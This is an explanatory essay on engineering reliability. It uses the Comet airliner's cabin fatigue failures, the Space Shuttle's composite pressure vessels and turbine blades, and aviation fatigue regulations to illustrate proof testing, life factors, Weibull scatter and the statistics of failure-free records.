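A crack in ductile metal can tear a little way as the load rises and then stop. A structure may therefore pass its proof test but be weaker afterward. Chell and colleagues cite a 1968 review listing several failures that investigators blamed on earlier overloading. They conclude that even when a part survives the test, engineers must estimate how much damage the test did before calling the part fit for service.

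An overload can also change how fast cracks grow afterwards. Engineers had generally expected it to slow them, because the metal stretched around the crack's tip squeezes the crack shut. Kobayashi and Terada's *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea* describes how this effect helped to mislead the Comet's designers. They had loaded their test cabin to twice its working pressure, which made it last longer. But NASA's *Advances in Understanding COPV Structural Life* reports that cracks grew faster after an overload. NASA engineers put small cracked metal specimens through the loads that the metal lining of a spacecraft's gas tank undergoes. Half of the specimens first had an overload large enough to make the metal yield, as such linings do in their first pressurisation. In one matched pair, the crack grew 0.0077 inches with the overload and 0.0022 inches without it. The overload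 had blunted the crack's tip, so the crack stayed open throughout every later cycle.

The industry standard had let engineers ignore the overload when calculating crack growth in later cycles, on the assumption that this was cautious. If cracks in the example tank grew 3.5 times as fast as the Paris law predicts, its guaranteed life would drop to about 2,900 fillings. That estimate is probably too pessimistic because the tank's proof stress was below the steel's yield strength, but even 2,900 fillings would give a life factor of about 5.

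### The same tank, later

A proof test result applies only to the article tested, in the condition it was in that day. In June 2025 a Starship upper stage exploded on its test stand in Texas while SpaceX was loading propellant. SpaceX founder Elon Musk said that preliminary data suggested a nitrogen tank had "failed below its proof pressure", according to CBS News' *SpaceX Starship upper stage explodes during countdown to engine test firing* (2025). A tank that has passed its proof test can fail below that pressure only if something has weakened it since. *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures* (2025) reports that the company's investigation blamed "undetectable or under-screened damage" to the tank. SpaceX lowered the operating pressure, added covers to protect the tanks while workers assemble the ship, and introduced new inspections for internal damage. Its engineers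 presumably added the covers because they thought tanks could be damaged after passing the test.

### The Shuttle's wrapped tanks

The hardest condition to check is that any break in service would be the kind the test was meant to catch. Each Space Shuttle orbiter carried 24 tanks of helium and nitrogen at up to 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi), about 340 times atmospheric pressure. A thin titanium liner kept the gas in, and a thick wrapping of Kevlar fibre in epoxy resin carried 70 to 80% of the load. These tanks saved 752 pounds per orbiter compared with metal ones.

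The designers expected the tank's liner to fail first, by fatigue, and wanted the tank to leak rather than burst. Kezirian, Johnson and Phoenix report in *Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels (COPV)* that engineers cycled 20 tanks until their liners failed and confirmed that the tanks leaked. The designers planned for 100 missions in 10 years and cycled test liners through four times as many pressurisations as those missions would need.

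Kevlar can also fail by stress rupture. Fibres under a steady load can break after a long time, and the tank then bursts without first leaking. The designers knew of this but thought the wrapping was strong enough to make it impossible in practice. Sutter, Jensen and colleagues, in *Material Issues in Space Shuttle Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels*, class such a burst as a catastrophic hazard, and Kezirian's 2010 slides on the same investigation put its energy at the equivalent of 14 pounds of TNT.

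Stress rupture depends on time under pressure, and the Shuttle flew fewer missions over many more years than planned. Discovery, the most flown orbiter, retired after 39 flights, and its tanks had used well under half of their allowed cycles. But they had been in service for almost three times the planned ten years, and ground crews sometimes filled tanks 12 days before a launch.

After the loss of the orbiter Columbia in 2003, NASA re-examined the tanks using decades of recently declassified test data from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In 2005 engineers estimated that the chance of a burst over the 113 flights so far had been one in five. No tank had burst, which was the likelier outcome even if the estimate was right. According to Kezirian's slides, the figure was too high to accept but not so high that the flight record discredited it.

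The proof test could not settle the matter. The makers pressurised each large tank once to about 6,500 psi, a third above its highest operating pressure of 4,875 psi. In Kevlar, the time to stress rupture falls with roughly the 24th power of the stress, so 1% more stress shortens the life by about a fifth. If fibre stress rose in proportion to pressure, one minute at 6,500 psi would use as much life as about 17 hours at 4,875 psi. Under the original procedures, a single flight used the equivalent of about 200 hours in the tanks serving the orbiter's manoeuvring engines.

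The test also damaged the tanks. It squeezed voids out of the wrapping and permanently enlarged every tank, some up to twice as much as others. The more a tank had grown, the more load its innermost fibres carried afterwards. Two of the 40-inch tanks were later burst, one in 1978 at 8,010 psi and one in 2006 at 7,667 psi. These pressures were up to 15% lower than engineers had expected from smaller tanks of similar design. At 4,875 psi, the fibres were therefore loaded to 64% of their strength. Because of the 24th power, such a shortfall greatly shortens the fibres' life. Kezirian and colleagues calculate that fibres 26% stronger would have lasted 242 times as long.

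The makers had recorded how much each tank grew in its proof test, and those records were more useful than the fact that every tank had passed, because engineers could use them to estimate the fibre stress in each tank in the fleet. They replaced the two worst tanks, both on the orbiter Atlantis, with spares. Ground crews began filling tanks in two stages, to let them cool in between, and filled them closer to launch. These changes cut the manoeuvring-engine tanks' use from about 200 equivalent hours a flight to 105, and lowering their pressure to 4,450 psi cut it to 35. For the last 15 flights that were planned in 2007, NASA's average estimate of the chance of a burst was 1 in 489.

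Part of that improvement came from reinterpreting old data. The Livermore tests had seemed to show that life falls with the 20.5th power of stress, not the 24th, which would have meant shorter lives for tanks at moderate stress. The engineers argued that summer heat had stretched the soft aluminium liners of the test tanks, and that topping up the pressure afterwards had raised the load on the fibres. They had temperature data to support this, but every correction they made to the data improved the estimate, and Kezirian concedes in the slides that NASA probably could not have justified flying without this correction.

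NASA had enough spare tanks for one check. Engineers took one of the two tanks from Atlantis, which were among those they trusted least, and kept it hot and under pressure until it burst. Russell, Flynn and colleagues report in *Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels (COPV) Stress Rupture Test Part 2* that it lasted the equivalent of more than 3 million hours, ten to a hundred times longer than the model had led NASA to expect. That is strong evidence that the model underestimated how long the tanks would last, but it comes from a single tank, and engineers had to use a rule for the effect of heat to convert months of testing into millions of hours. NASA did not change its risk estimate, and it filled the manoeuvring-engine tanks to full pressure for the Shuttle's last three flights.

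## From tested cycles to untested ones

The makers of the example tank could calculate how many fillings it would take to grow a dangerous crack, because they knew how its steel cracks and how big a crack the proof test could have missed. For something more complicated, such as an aircraft cabin with thousands of rivet holes, engineers also run a life test. They load a test article repeatedly until it breaks or has lasted much longer than the planned life of the real thing. They then argue that the articles in service will not break, because they will go through fewer cycles.

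### Fatigue and scatter

Fatigue is cracking under repeated loads, any one of which the material could carry without trouble. To measure it, engineers break many small samples of a metal, each at its own constant stress, and plot the stress against the number of cycles the sample lasted. This is an S–N curve, for stress and number. Over much of its length it follows a simple rule:

N = C ÷ S^b

C and b are constants that engineers measure for each metal. If b is 5, raising the stress by 20% divides the life by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and doubling the stress divides it by 32. Steel has a stress below which it can bear repeated loading indefinitely. Aluminium alloys generally don't, as the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains.

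An aircraft meets loads of many sizes, and engineers use the curve to add up the damage they do. If b is 5, one cycle at 1.2 times a reference stress does as much damage as about 2.5 reference cycles, and one at half the reference stress does 1/32 as much as a reference cycle. *Some Observations to Recent Full Scale Faigtue Tests* (Yiu, Bulmer and Webb, 2023) describes using this method to convert the loads of a whole flight into one equivalent stress, and dropping the smallest loads from a test to save time.

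Identical parts under identical loads last for different times, a variation engineers call scatter. James and Galton had seen it in their two similar iron bars. A part's life depends on its worst spot, perhaps a rough rivet hole or a place where the sheet is slightly thin. Because the S–N curve is steep, small differences in stress cause much larger differences in life. If b is 5, a sheet that is 5% too thin lasts nearly a quarter less time. For highly stressed structures built to the same drawings, the Comet inquiry's advisers expected the longest life to be at least nine times the shortest.

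### Safe life and the life factor

A part's safe life is the number of cycles after which its owner must replace it, even if it shows no damage. Engineers set it by dividing the life measured in a test by a life factor, also called a scatter factor. If a landing gear lasts 60,000 landings in a test and the factor is 3, airlines must scrap landing gear of the same design after 20,000 landings.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from a factor of 3 for a test of one specimen. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) allows a maker to use this figure only if it understands how such parts fail from tests and service of similar ones, controls its materials and manufacturing closely, and tests a full-scale part that represents the real one. The maker must then adjust the factor for the number of specimens, any difference between test loads and service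 loads, and the metal's scatter, using strengths that 99% of the material should exceed, with 95% confidence. A maker that can't meet the conditions must justify its own factor of 3 or more. This will usually apply to the designer of a one-off machine, because there are no similar parts in service.

A factor of 3 on life in a test gives little protection against underestimating the loads. If b is 5, a stress only 25% higher than in the test shortens life by a factor of about 3 (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05).

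### What one survivor proves

Suppose that one part has survived four service lifetimes in a test. To find out what this proves about other parts, engineers need a formula for scatter, and a common choice is the Weibull distribution. It gives the share of parts that last at least t cycles as

R(t) = e^−(t/L)^k

where L sets the typical life and k, the shape, describes the scatter. A high k means that lives are bunched together. If k is 4, a part that outlasts 90% of the others lives about twice as long as one that outlasts only 10%. If k is 2, it lives nearly five times as long, and if k is 1, about 22 times.

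If only 5% of all parts could last four lifetimes, the one tested would have had a 1 in 20 chance of surviving, and a lower chance if the parts were any worse. Engineers who are willing to dismiss such luck can say with 95% confidence that at least 5% of parts will last four lifetimes.

That is a weak claim, but the Weibull formula lets us derive a stronger one about a single lifetime. Dividing t by 4 divides the exponent by 4^k, so the share that survives one lifetime is at least 0.05^(1/4^k). This lower bound is 98.8% if k is 4, 83% if k is 2, and 47% if k is 1.

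| Length of service, as a share of the tested life | Surviving share, shape 4 | Surviving share, shape 2 | Surviving share, shape 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 98.8% | 83% | 47% |
| One half | 83% | 47% | 22% |
| Equal | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One and a half times | 1 in 4 million | 0.1% | 1% |

All these figures are minimums at 95% confidence, so the last row means only that the test cannot rule out nearly every part having failed by then. When lives vary little from part to part, the guarantee is much stronger below the tested life and much weaker above it, because the whole batch might fail just after the tested life.

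The extrapolation depends on the value of k, and a single surviving specimen gives no information about it, so engineers have to take it from earlier tests of similar parts. If the nine-to-one range that the Comet advisers described runs from the weakest 1% of structures to the strongest 1%, k is about 2.8. One specimen lasting four lifetimes without failure would then show that at least 94% of parts survive one lifetime. Testing more specimens can make up for greater scatter, but it takes many. To show that at least 98.8% survive one lifetime, engineers would need 16 specimens to survive four lifetimes if k is 2, and 64 if k is 1.

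The owner of the example tank could have a copy built and filled 2,200 times, four times the 550 fillings wanted. If k were 4 and the copy survived, the test would show that at least 98.8% of such tanks last 550 fillings, so up to one in 86 could still burst by then. If the copy survived only 50 fillings, a life factor of 4 would support a limit of 12.

### The Comet's test cabin

De Havilland designed the Comet to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice the height of other airliners of the late 1940s. To let passengers breathe, the plane kept its cabin at up to 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, about 50% more than was usual. The cabin was pressurized and depressurized once per flight, so each flight was one cycle.

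British rules required a cabin to hold 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent stretching, and to be designed for twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed for 2.5 times the working pressure and tested to twice. Its engineers believed a cabin that survived this test undamaged would never fail by fatigue in service, and the Air Registration Board, which wrote the British requirements, agreed.

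This belief was reasonable in outline, since a cabin with plenty of spare strength has a low average stress, and a low stress means a long life. But fatigue cracks start where the stress is highest, while the cabin's strength depends roughly on the average stress over an area, because a ductile metal overloaded in one spot stretches and passes the load to the metal around it. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 psi near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches of skin, which was less than half the strength of the alloy. Government engineers later put strain gauges on a Comet and estimated 43,000 psi at the very edge.

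In June 1953, when Comets were already carrying passengers, the Board proposed testing cabins for fatigue with 15,000 loadings, at somewhat more than the working pressure to allow for scatter. The next month, de Havilland returned to the front section of cabin it had used for its strength tests. This had already been through about 30 loadings at between one and two times the working pressure, and another 2,000 at slightly over it. The company added about 16,000 more. In September, after some 18,000 in all, the skin cracked at the corner of a window.

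No Comet had yet made more than about 800 flights, so 18,000 cycles looked like a life factor of over 20. The factor was only 1.8 for the 10,000 flights that de Havilland wanted from each aircraft. With a Weibull shape parameter of 2.8, such a test would have shown only that at least 56% of cabins would last 10,000 flights, even if the test section had matched the cabins in service.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet services while a committee looked for possible causes, including fire, violent gusts and wing fatigue, and had the aircraft modified to guard against each. De Havilland's designers did not suspect the cabin, because they thought the 18,000 loadings had removed any doubt about it. Comets went back into service on 23 March. On 8 April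 another broke up near Naples after 900 flights, killing 21.

Both aircraft had held 1.33 times their working pressure in proof tests about two months before they were lost. Judging by its average flight time, the first one flew only about 170 more times after its test.

Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a whole Comet, G-ALYU, into a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin. They used water because a cabin filled with compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts. G-ALYU had already made 1,230 flights, and the cabin split from the corner of a window after the equivalent of another 1,830, for a total of about 3,060. Because the test left out vibration and the loads of take-off and landing, the laboratory's head of structures thought 3,060 cycles might correspond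 to about 2,500 real flights.

Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, was not convinced that fatigue had caused the crashes. He thought two aircraft were unlikely to fail at around 1,000 flights if the average life was 3,000. His doubt was reasonable, because with a shape of 2.8 and a median life of 3,000 flights, only about 3% of cabins would fail by 1,000. But one test could not show that 3,000 was the average, and the three lives differed by a factor of only 3.4, well within the range of nine. The Court concluded that fatigue was the cause after finding signs of it in wreckage from Elba, beside a bolt hole at the corner of a window in the cabin roof.

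### How an overload hid the weakness

Scatter could not easily explain the test section's much longer life. Even if the section had been the longest-lived of all cabins, a nine-to-one ratio between the longest and shortest lives would have put the shortest at 2,000 flights. The inquiry decided that the earlier overloads were at least part of the reason.

If the stress at the window corner was 43,000 psi at working pressure, twice that pressure should have produced 86,000 psi, about 30% more than the alloy could bear. The cabin held because the metal at the corner stretched permanently. When the testers released the pressure, the surrounding skin sprang back to its old size and compressed the stretched metal. The next filling had to relieve that compression before it put the corner in tension, so the peak stress there was much lower than before.

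A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the alloy stretches freely once the stress reaches 45,000 psi. Under twice the working pressure, the corner reaches 45,000 psi and stays there. Releasing the pressure takes away 86,000 psi, leaving the corner under 41,000 psi of compression. The next filling to working pressure adds 43,000 psi, so the peak is only 2,000 psi. An ordinary proof test to 1.33 times the working pressure would have lowered the peak only to about 31,000 psi. Real alloys harden as they stretch, so the true reduction in peak stress would have been smaller.

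Production Comets never had the larger overload. De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, told the inquiry that he had known an overload might lengthen the life of the test section but had thought the margin was large enough to cover it. The Court accepted this as reasonable, given what engineers knew in 1953.

The test differed in other ways besides the overload. The section was only part of a cabin, closed off by a stiff wall near the critical windows, and de Havilland loaded it with pressure alone. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reports a later tank test of another retired Comet, G-ALYR, without wing loads. G-ALYR lasted about twice as long as G-ALYU, and its cracks grew more slowly.

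| Cabin | Loading | Cycles at failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost near Naples | Service | 900 |
| Aircraft lost near Elba | Service | 1,290 |
| G-ALYU | Service, then pressure and wing loads | about 3,060 |
| G-ALYR | Service, then pressure only | about 6,000 (first crack on the point of running) |
| De Havilland's test section | Overloads, then pressure only | about 18,000 |

With so few cabins, some of these differences may be due to chance, and Atkinson and colleagues thought the data too limited for reliable analysis. They still concluded that the simplifications that make a full-scale test practical probably also make the structure last longer than it would in service.

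They also found that there was little time to catch a crack. By the time one was a quarter of an inch long, about 90% of its life had gone. Although they had stripped the paint and were watching the corners, they missed one crack until it was 3.4 inches long. Another ran from 7 inches to about 12 feet in a single cycle.

By November 1954 the Board had decided that makers of certain new airliners would need at least two airframes for testing, one for strength and the other for fatigue. British requirements followed in July 1956. They called for repeated loading of a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work", according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*.

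### The Shuttle's turbine blades

De Havilland misread its life test because the test article differed from the aircraft. For the Space Shuttle's main engines, NASA had results from real parts but relaxed the rule for using them. Feynman's appendix on the Challenger accident traces how the rule changed.

NASA seems to have begun with an FAA rule for aircraft engines, which required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as any engine would be allowed to run in service. NASA hoped to allow ten missions, so each sample would have had to last twenty. Feynman pointed out that two engines might last well and a third fail early, in which case he thought the limit should be half the third engine's life.

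Mechanics had to replace the engines' pumps so often that NASA began applying the rule to individual parts, such as the blades of the turbine that drove the high-pressure fuel pump, instead of to whole engines. Inspectors found three cracked blades in one turbine after 1,900 seconds of running, and none in another after 4,200.

Engineers converted these times to seconds at full power (109% of the engine's rated power). Based on material data, they estimated that blades would last twice as long at 104%, the level the Shuttle normally used, so they halved running times at that level. Nobody had studied the uncertainty in this conversion. On this scale, the earliest cracks had appeared at 1,375 seconds, and NASA made that the limit for all blades of that kind.

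NASA defended its 1,375-second limit by pointing to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. The limit looked cautious because it was less than half that time. "We have fooled ourselves in three ways", Feynman wrote. First, NASA had relied on a single good turbine, although two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Second, it had dropped the requirement to test for twice the permitted time. Third, it had set the limit at a running time at which inspectors had seen a crack.

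The crack might also have formed earlier, because the previous inspection had been at 1,100 seconds. Later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. About two-thirds of the blade sets that ran for more than 1,375 seconds had cracks. The original rule would have set the limit at 550 seconds, because 1,100 seconds was the longest time known to be free of cracks. That is about one 500-second mission at full power, or two at 104%. By the end of Challenger's last flight, one of its engines would have been very close to the 1,375-second limit.

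NASA then argued that a cracked blade had not failed until it broke, and no blade had broken. The FAA counts a cracked blade as failed, so the time between cracking and breaking provides margin beyond the factor of 2. Under NASA's definition, inspectors could look for cracks between flights and replace any cracked blades, on the assumption that a new crack would not have time to break a blade during the next mission.

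Feynman allowed that this might be true, but asked how anyone knew that cracks always grew slowly enough. The evidence was three engines that had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, without losing a blade. The FAA was considering giving credit for the time cracks take to grow, but only if the materials were well tested and the models well understood, and the Shuttle's engines met neither condition.

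Engineers may have solved the problem by changing the blades. They altered the shape, added insulation against sudden heating, and shot-peened the surface by pelting it with small hard pellets. Peening stretches the surface, and the metal below then compresses it, much as the overload did at the Comet's window corners. But NASA could treat the blades that flew as well as those it tested. When Feynman wrote, none of the new blades had cracked.

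### Two lifetimes and a limit of validity

Makers of airliners now test whole structures, or large parts of them, for at least two design lives. Yiu and colleagues describe the usual sequence for metal control surfaces. Engineers first run the part for two lifetimes under loads like those of real flights. They then saw small notches where a crack would be most dangerous and run the part for another lifetime to see how the cracks grow. Finally, they apply the heaviest load expected in service.

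Halfway through the third lifetime of one such test, on part of a business jet's wing, inspectors found a crack that nobody had cut. It measured about 5 by 3 millimetres by the first inspection method, and about 6 by 4 once gauges were fitted at its tips. If the test had stopped after two lifetimes, engineers might never have known that the part could crack there.

Two lifetimes without failure are weak evidence on their own. Even with a shape of 4, one survivor shows only that at least 83% of structures would last one lifetime. After the test, makers therefore take the structure apart to look for small cracks, or load it to measure its remaining strength. They also design for damage tolerance, which means assuming that cracks exist and planning inspections to find them before they become critical.

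Inspections work best when the structure has a single crack. In an old aircraft, small cracks may grow at many rivets in the same row, or in several neighbouring frames, because they have all carried the same stress for the same number of flights. Cracks that are each too small to detect reliably can together leave the structure too weak. The FAA calls this widespread fatigue damage, and its *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) first required makers of new airliners to show, with full-scale test evidence, that it would not happen within the aircraft's planned life.

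Since 2011 the FAA's guidance has centred on a "limit of validity", a number of flights or flying hours that no aircraft of the type may exceed. The FAA accepts that a well-maintained aircraft could in theory fly for ever, but it would need more and more repairs as it aged, and engineers can identify those repairs only as far as their tests and experience extend. The FAA calls working out every repair needed for endless flying "an unbounded problem". An aircraft past the limit may still be sound, but nobody has evidence that the maintenance programme will keep it so.

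To set the limit, a maker proposes a number of flights, normally the planned life, and lists every part of the structure that repeats the same detail at the same stress. It then tests these parts at full scale and checks for damage. If they are not strong enough at the proposed number, the maker can lower it, or keep it and require airlines to replace or strengthen the weak parts before their aircraft reach it. The FAA lets the maker consider maintenance costs when making that choice.

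Airliners can enter service before the fatigue test is finished, but until then no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test article has completed cycles. If the test has reached 30,000 cycles, no aircraft may exceed 15,000 flights, and the limit rises only as the test continues. NASA used the same rule for its turbine blades, requiring tests to run twice the permitted time, but gave it up.

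The European regulator, EASA, has a similar requirement in *CS 25.571 Damage tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*. For older American designs, *14 CFR Part 26* lets makers support their test evidence and analysis with service records and findings from teardowns of heavily flown aircraft. To raise a limit, a maker must re-examine the tests and the maintenance programme, and the FAA expects more full-scale testing.

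## What a run of successes can prove

An owner without a spare tank to break can't run a life test, but still has the record of 50 successful fillings. Suppose the owner knows nothing else about the tank, not even what it is made of or whether it passed a proof test. A record that contains only successes is called zero-failure evidence. Its strength is easy to calculate if each filling is an independent trial with the same chance of failure.

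If that chance is p, the tank survives n fillings in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tank with a 10% chance of bursting at each filling would survive 50 only about once in 200 tries, so the owner can reasonably rule out a chance that high. A tank with a 1% chance would survive 50 fillings 61% of the time, so the owner can't rule that out. The cut-off is one time in 20, as in a life test. Solving

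(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

gives p = 5.8%. This is the 95% upper bound, because any higher chance would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time.

The rule of three approximates this bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n. For 50 successes that is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%.

After 50 successful fillings, an owner who relies only on the count can't rule out that the tank bursts on average once in 17 fillings. To be 95% confident that the tank has at least a 90% chance of surviving 500 more, the owner would need about 14,200 successful fillings, about 28 times the 500 wanted.

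The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Those successes gave a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the probability of losing an orbiter on each flight. NASA would have needed about 300,000 successful flights to support its managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Another 87 successful flights followed before the loss of Columbia, and those 87 alone gave an upper bound of 3.4%. In all, the Shuttle program lost two orbiters in 135 flights, or 1.5%. Based on the flight record alone, neither accident was surprising.

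### Laplace's rule

The chance that the next filling will succeed can't be calculated from an upper bound alone. It also depends on how plausible each value of p was before the first filling, which no count of successes can determine. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

On that assumption, the chance of n successes in a row is the average of s^n over all success rates s between 0 and 1, which is 1/(n + 1). Before the first filling, the tank therefore had a 1/51 chance of surviving 50 and a 1/551 chance of surviving 550. The chance that a tank with 50 successes will go on to 550 is the second figure divided by the first:

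(1/551) ÷ (1/51) = 51/551, or about 9%

For one more filling, the same calculation gives 51/52, or 98%. In general, after n successes, the probability that the next m will all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is close to one half, so by this rule a machine with a perfect record of any length has about an even chance of repeating it.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise and added that somebody who understood why the sun rises could be far more confident than the rule allowed. Somebody who understands how the tank works can also be far more confident. Laplace's starting assumption gives the tank only a 50% chance of surviving its first filling, which no buyer of a welded steel tank believes.

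### The billion-hour problem

Counting successes works worst where the required chance of failure is lowest. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody should expect one in the working life of an aircraft type. This means no more than one per billion flight hours, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show this with 95% confidence. A thousand copies of a system running day and night would take about 340 years to reach that total.

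*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy could expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, and testers with 10,000 copies 114 years. Speeding up the test helps only if the system normally works slowly. If a system handled one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect the first failure in about 16 months. But a flight control system already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

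Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could extrapolate from faults they had already fixed. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six faults. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after programmers removed 23 faults, but the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. Backup software doesn't avoid the problem. Two programs that each fail once in 30,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours if their failures were independent, but nobody could test for independence at such low rates.

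Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that confidence in reliability this high has to come mostly from what people had reason to believe before the test. Western aviation regulators accept evidence of careful design and checking instead of a statistical demonstration that software is free of dangerous design faults.

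### The worst belief consistent with the record

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, later worked out how much such a belief contributes. Their method needs only one number from an assessor, the prior confidence P that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in question. The assessor doesn't have to say how often a faulty system would fail, because the method assumes whatever failure rate makes the forecast worst. This is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, where "Bayesian" means that the assessor starts with a probability and revises it in light of evidence.

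If a faulty system fails with chance q at each use, then after n successes the probability that the next m uses will all succeed is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

Imagine 1,000 tanks like the owner's. 864 can't fail, and 136 have a flaw that gives them a 1 in 200 chance of bursting at each filling. After 50 fillings, all 864 sound tanks and about 106 flawed ones are left, or about 970 altogether. After 500 more fillings, about 9 flawed tanks are left, for a total of about 873. A tank that has survived 50 fillings therefore has a chance of 873 ÷ 970, or about 90%, of surviving the next 500.

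The owner doesn't know that a flawed tank bursts once in 200 fillings. Other values give better odds.

| Chance that a flawed tank bursts at each filling | Flawed tanks left after 50 fillings | Flawed tanks left after 550 fillings | Chance that a tank with 50 successes survives 500 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| 1 in 200 | 106 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 129 | 78 | 95% |
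| 1 in 10,000 | 135 | 129 | 99% |

Fifty fillings would have exposed nearly all the flawed tanks if they burst often, and most of them would last another 500 if they burst very rarely. The worst case is a failure rate in between, low enough for a flawed tank to survive the first 50 fillings but high enough for it to burst during the next 500. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no mixture of different failure rates among the flawed tanks would give a lower chance of surviving those 500 fillings.

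Laplace's assumption that all failure rates are equally likely is not cautious, although it looks it. Suppose again that 864 of the 1,000 tanks can't fail, but that the flawed ones have failure rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Most of the flawed tanks would then burst within a few fillings, so a tank that had survived 50 would almost certainly be sound, and the owner would calculate a 99.7% chance of its surviving 500 more. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that this initial pessimism is deceptive because it makes confidence grow very quickly.

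Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured the difference in a related case. They solved the general version of the worst-case problem, in which the assessor can say how likely the chance of failure is to lie in each of several ranges. By Laplace's rule, 4,602 successes are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will all succeed. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that Laplace's assumption gives to three ranges and took the worst case for everything else. 99% confidence then required between 39,000 and 47,000 successes, depending on where the ranges began and ended. An assessor who used Laplace's rule would therefore skip about nine-tenths of the testing, purely because of details in the assumption that the assessor probably had no evidence for.

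### The confidence horizon

In the 2022 paper, Bishop and his co-authors used the worst-case formula to calculate the confidence horizon, which is the amount of future operation that a failure-free record and a prior confidence support at a chosen confidence level. The horizon is a multiple of past operation, so the same figures apply to 50 fillings and to 50 million miles. Their table gives the prior confidence that each multiple requires. The figures for the tank are as follows.

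| Further fillings | Multiple of the record | Prior confidence needed for 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 50 | 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 250 | 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 500 | 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An owner who starts out 26% sure that the tank can't fail can reach 90% confidence in the next ten fillings, and most of that confidence comes from the record of 50 successes. To reach 90% for the next 500 fillings, the owner has to start at 86%, and the record adds only four points. For 5,000, it adds about one. Bishop and colleagues write that their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air". An owner who starts at 50% can be only about 60% sure that the next 500 fillings will succeed. That is still far above Laplace's 9%, because Laplace's assumption gives no weight to the possibility that the tank can't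 fail.

Their example is a fleet of self-driving vehicles, whose makers start with a few cars and add more as the safe miles accumulate. With a prior confidence of 92%, a year without a mishap in a fleet of constant size gives 95% confidence in five more years without one. If the makers keep adding vehicles at a steady rate, the five years drop to about a year and a half, because the larger fleet reaches the same number of vehicle-months sooner. They think the full method suits simple vehicles in places like mines and factories. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for early operation, since nobody can be very confident that such complex software has no dangerous faults.

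### Where the prior confidence comes from

Taken literally, the method requires some probability that the system can never fail, but every steel tank will fail if someone fills it often enough. Bishop and colleagues allow a weaker belief, that the chance of failure is too small to matter over the period in question. If the chance were one in a million per filling, the tank's risk of failing over 500 more fillings would be 0.05%.

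Assigning a number to such a belief is harder. Strigini and Povyakalo note that experts tend to judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Engineers rarely get that feedback on dangerous failures. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using the record of earlier products by the same organisation and process, although a long failure-free life doesn't prove that a product had no faults.

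The three authors of the 2022 paper returned to the question two years later. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who accepts a claim that a new system fails at most once in a billion uses. The assessor is 99% sure that the claim is right and thinks that, if it is wrong, the system might fail as often as once in 1,000 uses. The worst-case risk at the next use is

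0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 100,000

This is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the claim is wrong. If the designers showed a lower failure rate with the same 99% confidence, the risk would hardly change. The estimated risk falls slowly as uses without an accident accumulate. Somebody who is 80% confident in a claim of 1 in 100,000, and has no idea how bad the system might be if the claim is wrong, needs about 1,000 uses without an accident to support a figure of 1 in 10,000.

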